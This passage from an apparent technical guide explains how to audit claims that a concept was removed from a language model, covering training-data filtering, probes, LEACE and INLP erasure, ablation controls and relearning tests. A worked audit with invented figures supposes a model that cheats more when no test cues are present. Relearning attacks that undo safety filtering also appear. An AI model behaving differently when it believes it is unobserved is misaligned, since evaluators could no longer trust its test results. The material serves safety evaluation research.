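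A developer can also try to keep a model from learning the material at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats and then trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which took out 8.4 per cent of the main training set. The weaker filter used the same list, but in the last phase of training it also used a classifier to restore harmless documents that the list had caught. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects.

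They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the missing kind of text, whereas a few hundred steps or fewer had typically undone earlier safeguards. Training on unrelated text restored nothing. O'Brien and colleagues caution that anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be harder to obtain than the extra computing power.

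Models trained on filtered data still performed well when a passage in the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attack that combined retraining with such a passage.

Filtering training data also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. Filtering out toxic text has not reliably made models harder to push into toxic behaviour, and O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because toxic behaviour doesn't require precise knowledge. Evaluation awareness would probably be hard to filter out for a similar reason, since a model that has read nothing about AI testing could still notice that a scenario is contrived.

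The text that a filter keeps may also imply facts that it removes. Suppose a filter deletes every document that gives 1948 as the founding year of the World Health Organization, but keeps a report of its fiftieth anniversary in 1998. The model can still work out the year. Such clues are proxies, like those in the loan table, but spread over billions of documents. Deeb and Roger define removal only for facts that are practically impossible to guess. Such a fact counts as removed if the weights would be the same, apart from chance, had the fact been different. Filtering can meet that standard for an arbitrary detail that appears nowhere in the remaining text, but not for a conclusion that general biology supports.

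*Deep Ignorance* gives only indirect evidence on how much a model can infer. Always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent on the original four-option test, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that never shows the model the options together, and the filtered models scored at chance on it. This is good evidence that the models lacked the specific facts. But the questions covered single facts, not conclusions that take several steps of reasoning, and the models were small. A more capable model trained on the same filtered text could infer more of what the filter had removed.

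## How to test a claim that a concept was removed

A fairly short series of tests would have exposed most of the failures described so far. An auditor can run them in this order:

1. Decide which of the four claims to test.
2. Fit the eraser and the probes on separate data.
3. Train fresh probes of several classes.
4. Repeat the probing within task groups.
5. Probe again at later layers.
6. Measure the model's behaviour.
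7. Test relearning, if the claim covers the weights.

The early steps are cheap, and a failure at one of them can make the expensive ones unnecessary.

### Decide which claim to test

| Claim | Tests it needs | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Search the data for the listed words or columns | One of them is still there |
| Guardedness | Fresh probes of every class the claim names, on new data; also within task groups if an attacker may know the task label | Any of these probes beats chance by more than the tolerance |
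| Disuse | Change the concept in the input of the edited model and compare outputs; probe later layers | The output still changes with the concept |
| Resistance to relearning | Brief retraining, compared with a model that never had the concept | The concept returns faster than the comparison model learns it |

Passing the tests in one row doesn't support the claim in another. For guardedness, the team should set the tolerance, such as two percentage points above chance, before seeing any results, because it is easy to loosen the definition of "close to chance" afterwards to fit them.

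### Separate the data

The audit needs three sets of examples: one to fit the eraser, one to train the probes and one to test them. He and colleagues showed that a linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit LEACE will score at chance, regardless of how it would score on new text. A random split can put near-copies of a prompt in different sets, which lets a probe succeed by recognising the prompt, so all examples from the same source or template should go into the same set.

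A useful check is to shuffle the concept labels, then train and test a probe on them. The probe should score at chance. If it scores 54 per cent when the team expected 50, the team has the wrong baseline, perhaps because one class is more common or because someone picked the best of several probes on the test data. The later numbers can't be trusted if this check fails, but passing it gives no evidence about whether the concept was removed.

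The team must also probe the same vectors it edits, which is easy to get wrong. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives two examples. Some software returns a model's last vectors only after rescaling them, and blocks in the Mamba model design return the running sum before adding their own output. The vector Mamba returned differed from the correct one by 31 per cent of its length in the middle of the network and by more than 90 per cent at either end. The program gives no error message when this happens.

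### Train fresh probes

After an ablation, the original probe usually fails because the edit removed the direction it relied on. Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. Jiang then deleted the direction a probe had found and trained a new probe on the edited vectors. For a transformer on the bracket task, probe accuracy was 100 per cent both before the deletion and after retraining. For a Mamba model that tracked whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, accuracy went from 98.7 to 98.8 per cent.

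As in the toy model of refusal with two coordinates, other directions still carried the same information. On the bracket task, the deletion lowered the model's accuracy by nearly a third but left all the information a new probe needed to detect the concept.

The new probes should include a logistic regression, a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel and at least two neural networks of different sizes, since each has missed concepts that another detected. Every probe should also be run on the unedited vectors, because a probe that can't detect the concept there can't show that it was removed. If all the probes stay within the tolerance on the edited vectors, the concept is hard to recover for classifiers like these with this much training data. If any probe exceeds it, the vectors aren't guarded against that class of classifier, even if the other probes stay within it.

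### Memorising words

A probe that beats chance may have memorised each word's label without learning anything general about the concept. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily probes do this. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, kept it the same in every sentence, and trained probes to predict it. A probe can succeed at this task only by memorising. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

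| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained a tenth of a point on the real task and over twenty points on the random one, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that the vectors represent grammar in any organised way.

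Low selectivity doesn't prove that a probe only memorised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that random labels depend only on the word's identity, which the representation contains, so a probe that extracts information well will do well on both real and random labels. The paper's own probe scored 74.5 per cent on random labels, which would have made it the least selective of those compared, but its other tests suggested the opposite. In an audit of erasure, a concept that a probe recovers only through individual words still leaks if an attacker's texts use the same words. Testing the probe on words or templates absent from its training data shows how far the leak extends.

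### Counting bits instead of correct answers

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine a sender who has both the vectors and the labels, and a receiver who has only the vectors. The sender transmits the labels in blocks:

1. For the first block of t₁ labels, the sender uses a plain code, which takes t₁ log₂ K bits if there are K possible labels.
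2. Both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far.
3. The sender encodes the next block using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gave probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until the receiver has every label.

The total is the description length, which is short if the probe predicts well after seeing few examples. In Voita and Titov's experiments, the blocks began at 0.1 per cent of the data and roughly doubled each time.

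A probe on the lowest layer of the language model ELMo scored 93.7 per cent on real part-of-speech labels and 96.3 per cent on random ones, even though the random labels were meaningless. Description length was shorter for the real labels, at about 173,000 bits compared with 302,000 for the random ones. Comparing accuracy gave the wrong result in eight of ten probe designs, while comparing description length never did.

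*Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) uses the same measure to check whether a concept was removed. Suppose 5,000 balanced yes-or-no labels take 900 bits to encode with a probe before erasure and 3,500 afterwards, while the final probe's accuracy is unchanged. The erasure has made the concept harder to learn without removing it. If the length rises to 5,000 bits, using the probe saves nothing over encoding each label with one bit.

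The measure is less useful for faint leaks. A probe that gives every answer 55 per cent confidence, and is right that often, saves only 0.007 bits per label, or 36 bits over the whole set. A confident mistake that gives the correct label a probability of 1 per cent takes almost six bits more than the plain code, so about seven of them would hide the leak. Counting correct answers on a large test set works better for leaks this small.

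### How many examples

If the true accuracy is p₁ and chance is p₀, a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level has an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference when the number of test examples is about

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]².

The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80 per cent. To detect an accuracy of 55 per cent against 50, the numerator is 0.98 + 0.42 = 1.40. Dividing by 0.05 and squaring gives about 780 examples. For 52 per cent, dividing the same numerator by 0.02 and squaring gives about 4,900. An audit needs about four times as many examples to detect a leak half as large.

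With 200 examples, the test would detect a true accuracy of 55 per cent only about three times in ten. An auditor who observed exactly 50 per cent on such a sample would have a 95 per cent confidence interval of 43 to 57 per cent, which is compatible with a serious leak. With 4,900 examples, the interval would be 48.6 to 51.4 per cent. The upper end of the interval is the number to compare with the tolerance, because a small sample can easily give a result "not significantly above chance" even when there is a leak.

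These figures assume independent examples. If prompts come in groups of m from one template, and ρ is the correlation between the probe's successes within a group, the audit needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many examples. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.3, it needs about 2,900 instead of 780. Trying many probes raises the chance of at least one false alarm, which reaches 40 per cent with ten independent probes each tested at the 5 per cent level. The team can avoid this by choosing the strongest probe on part of the training data and running only that probe, once, on the test set.

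### Within groups and after more layers

The auditor then trains and tests a separate probe on the examples with each task label, because erasure can leave or even create leakage within these groups. If any probe exceeds the tolerance, anyone who knows the task label can recover some of the concept, even when the pooled result is at chance. Knowing the label doesn't help these probes if they all stay within the tolerance. Each group needs the full sample size, so a rare label may have too few examples for a conclusion.

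A variant of the shuffled-label control can separate the concept from something correlated with it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether patching in a vector from a model's chain of reasoning would recover the right answer. Vectors from early in the chain worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position alone. The control shuffled labels only among vectors at the same position, which kept the labels' correlation with position but removed any other relation between labels and vectors. Probes trained on the real labels had a higher AUROC than the control. The average difference was 0.284 on a Llama model with eight billion parameters and 0.263 on a slightly smaller Qwen model. An auditor of evaluation awareness could likewise shuffle the labels "test" and "real" separately among harmful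 and harmless prompts.

Then the auditor leaves the eraser in place and trains new probes on the output of each later layer, at every token position. If any probe succeeds, the concept has come back, and the auditor can't extend a claim about one layer to the whole model. If they all fail, the auditor still needs the behavioural test to confirm that the model doesn't use the concept.

A team that audits only the layer where its probe is most accurate may miss the layer where the model depends most on the concept. In Jiang's bracket experiments with Pythia-160M, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, at 98.8 per cent, but deleting its direction did the most damage at layer 7.

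### Amnesic probing

The test named after *Amnesic Probing* checks whether a model uses a concept by erasing the concept and measuring how much worse the model then does its main job. The first experiments erased grammatical concepts from BERT and measured how well it predicted words. A probe's accuracy in detecting a concept did not predict how much the model relied on that concept. A linear probe could tell where a phrase began with 85 per cent accuracy, yet erasing this information from the final layer left word-prediction accuracy at 94 per cent. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered it to 62 per cent.

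The test needs two controls. The first is to delete the same number of random directions, because any large deletion hurts performance. The second is to give the erased label back to the model as an extra input and retrain the last step. If performance returns, the missing label accounts for the loss. Retraining the last step also raises an unedited model's accuracy by three or four points, so a return to the original score is slightly short of a full recovery.

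*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiments with INLP, the original eraser, and two gentler ones. The table shows BERT's word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1 per cent with no deletion.

| Erased property | INLP | Random, as many as INLP | LEACE | Random, as many as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
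| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the property in two of three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. For grammatical relations, INLP had applied 779 projections to vectors with only 768 dimensions, so very little of the original information can have been left. With LEACE, deleting the property did more damage than random deletion in every case. The drop from deleting coarse parts of speech also shrank to about four points, so most of the drop under INLP probably came from losing other information.

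Deleting too little is just as misleading. On the odd-or-even task, Jiang found that deleting one direction barely affected Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M. Deleting up to 256 directions with INLP reduced their accuracy above chance by 71 and 89 per cent respectively, compared with 2.4 and 1.3 per cent for random directions. In one small Mamba model, by contrast, a new linear probe scored 51.4 per cent after INLP had deleted 23 directions from the last layer, but the model still answered as well as before. Since its answer was what INLP had erased, the information must have survived in a nonlinear form.

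Amnesic probing shows what the model relied on before the edit. The most direct way to test whether the edited model still uses the concept is to change the concept in the input and see if the output still changes. If the two methods disagree, the input test deserves more weight. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated pairs of medical posts that differed in one symptom and its consequences, and recorded how each change affected several models' diagnoses. They then estimated the same effects by erasing the symptom with LEACE. When they compared two changes, the LEACE estimates put the effects in the right order 46 per cent of the time, when chance would give about 50 per cent. The best method, which compared each post with a similar one that had the other value, was right 75 per cent of the time. An AI wrote the posts, so the exact figures may not carry over to real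 ones, but estimates from linear erasure need checking.

### Zero, mean or a borrowed value

An ablation has to put something in place of what it removes. Zero is the simplest choice and often a bad one. Suppose a coordinate x is about 9 in tests and 11 in real use, and a later unit outputs

max(0, 8 − x).

The unit outputs 0 on every real input, but setting x to zero makes it output 8. If the unit's output suppresses refusals, the model stops refusing because the ablation gave the later layer an input it never normally receives. Refusal doesn't depend on recognising a test, since the unit gives the same output when x is 9 and when it is 11, but a researcher may conclude from the ablation that it does.

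Mean ablation replaces the value with its average, here 10, which leaves the unit at 0. It fails when the values form two separate clusters. If x is −1 in tests and 1 in real use, the mean of 0 is a value that never occurs. Resample ablation avoids this by copying the value from another random input, but that value may contradict the rest of the vector. If half the inputs are tests, the copied value also matches the original value of the concept half the time, which reduces the measured effect. Projecting out a direction is zero ablation along that direction. LEACE preserves the average vector, so it behaves more like mean ablation.

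When these methods agree, the result is less likely to be caused by an unnatural input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its main experiments with zero and mean ablation. For attention heads and MLPs, the accuracy losses from the two methods had a correlation of 0.97. This is good evidence for whole components on those tasks, but the methods could still disagree for a single direction.

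Checking that a model's output is still well formed catches only gross damage. *Decodability is Not Causality* compared the features a truth probe uses with those that drive a model's answers, and interpreted an ablation only if the model still answered "True" or "False". All the ablations passed. In one test, deleting 16 features that ranked high both for the probe and for driving answers changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent (the prompts told the model to answer wrongly). The paper reasonably takes the consistent direction of the changes as a sign of causal control. But the study deleted features by setting them to zero, which could push all answers towards "False" and give much the same pattern even if the model could still tell true statements from false ones.

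### Comparing with other concepts

Random directions are a weak control because deleting most of them does almost nothing. In the same study, deleting the whole truth direction flipped 18.1 per cent of answers. Deleting the 16 shared features flipped 12.1 per cent, compared with 6.8 per cent for the 16 features best aligned with the probe and 0.7 per cent for 16 random features. If the random features had been the only comparison, the probe-aligned features would have looked important. Deleting the probe-aligned features also removed more than twice as much of the vector's length as deleting the shared ones, yet flipped fewer answers, so the size of a deletion doesn't explain its effect on behaviour.

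Li and Subramani show why a comparison with other tasks matters. They studied circuits, the sets of components that appear to carry out a task, for six tasks in five models. In circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, a typical example shared 88.6 per cent of its components with the task's common circuit. Removing that circuit usually hurt the task more than removing a random set of the same size. But it hurt the task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did, because the components were important to nearly every task. For circuits made of single neurons, the difference was 29.4 points, but only 3.9 per cent of an example's neurons belonged to the common circuit, so the neurons found on one set of prompts may not matter on the next.

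An auditor can borrow this comparison by erasing several unrelated concepts, such as formality or topic, with the same method and at the same layer. If they change the behaviour as much as the target does, the change is no evidence about the target. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) offers a score for the same problem. It combines C, how completely an edit changes what a probe finds about the target, with S, how far it leaves another property alone:

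reliability = 2CS / (C + S).

An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity (S) and zero completeness (C), so it scores zero. With C at 0.9 and S at 0.6, the score is 0.72. Both numbers come from probes, so the score misses whatever the probes miss. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports perfect completeness for its own method, which shows that the edit fully changed what those probes found.

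### Retraining the edited model

If the claim covers the weights and other people can train the model, the auditor should test how quickly the edited model relearns the concept. It passes if it relearns the concept no faster than a model that never had it. That result holds only for the data and number of training steps tested, which the auditor should choose in advance. If there is no model that never had the concept, retraining on unrelated text is a good substitute for the comparison.

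### A worked audit

Suppose a team uses LEACE on a 32-layer language model and announces that "evaluation awareness was removed at layer 20". The numbers in this example are invented.

The team has 20,000 prompts, half from tests and half from real use. Half of each kind are harmful. The team fits the eraser on 10,000 prompts, trains probes on 5,000 and tests them on the other 5,000, keeping all prompts from the same source in one set. It sets a tolerance of two percentage points above chance and plans to test guardedness, disuse and relearning.

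| Step | Invented result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | 50.2% | Chance is where it should be |
| Fresh linear probe | 94% before, 50.6% after | Within the tolerance |
| Fresh neural network | 96% before, 63% after | Fails |
| Linear probes within groups | 55% for harmful prompts, 54% for harmless | Fails |
| Linear probe at layer 28 | 88% | Fails |
| Cheating with and without test cues | 8% and 24% before, 15% and 23% after | Fails, with some effect |
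| Linear probe at layer 20 after retraining | 81% | Fails |

The linear result has a 95 per cent interval of 49.2 to 52.0 if the prompts are independent, so it only just meets the tolerance. The probes within groups succeed because the remaining difference between tests and real use points in opposite directions for harmful and harmless prompts. These two differences cancel in the pooled averages, which LEACE makes equal.

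For the behavioural step, the team gives the model 1,000 chances to cheat in each condition, with and without cues that reveal a test. Deleting a random direction leaves the cheating rate at 8 per cent with the cues and 24 per cent without them. Erasure raises cheating when the cues are present but hardly changes it when they are absent, so it is unlikely that erasure simply made the model more willing to cheat in general. The model still responds to the cues, though, which now change its cheating rate by 8 percentage points instead of 16.

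For the relearning step, the team builds the eraser into the network as an extra layer with trainable weights, then trains the whole model for 100 steps on ordinary conversations. None of these conversations involves a test, so they can't have taught the model to recognise one.

The labels record where each prompt came from, but nobody knows whether the model took it for a test or real use. At most, these results show that, on new prompts from similar sources, LEACE left linear probes at layer 20 almost unable to tell tests from real use when harmful and harmless prompts were pooled, and roughly halved the effect of test cues on cheating. A neural network could still make the distinction at layer 20. Linear probes could also make it when harmful and harmless prompts were analyzed separately, and at layer 28, and brief retraining restored much of the linear signal. The team can report that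 LEACE reduced one model's response to test cues, but it has to withdraw the claim that the concept was removed.
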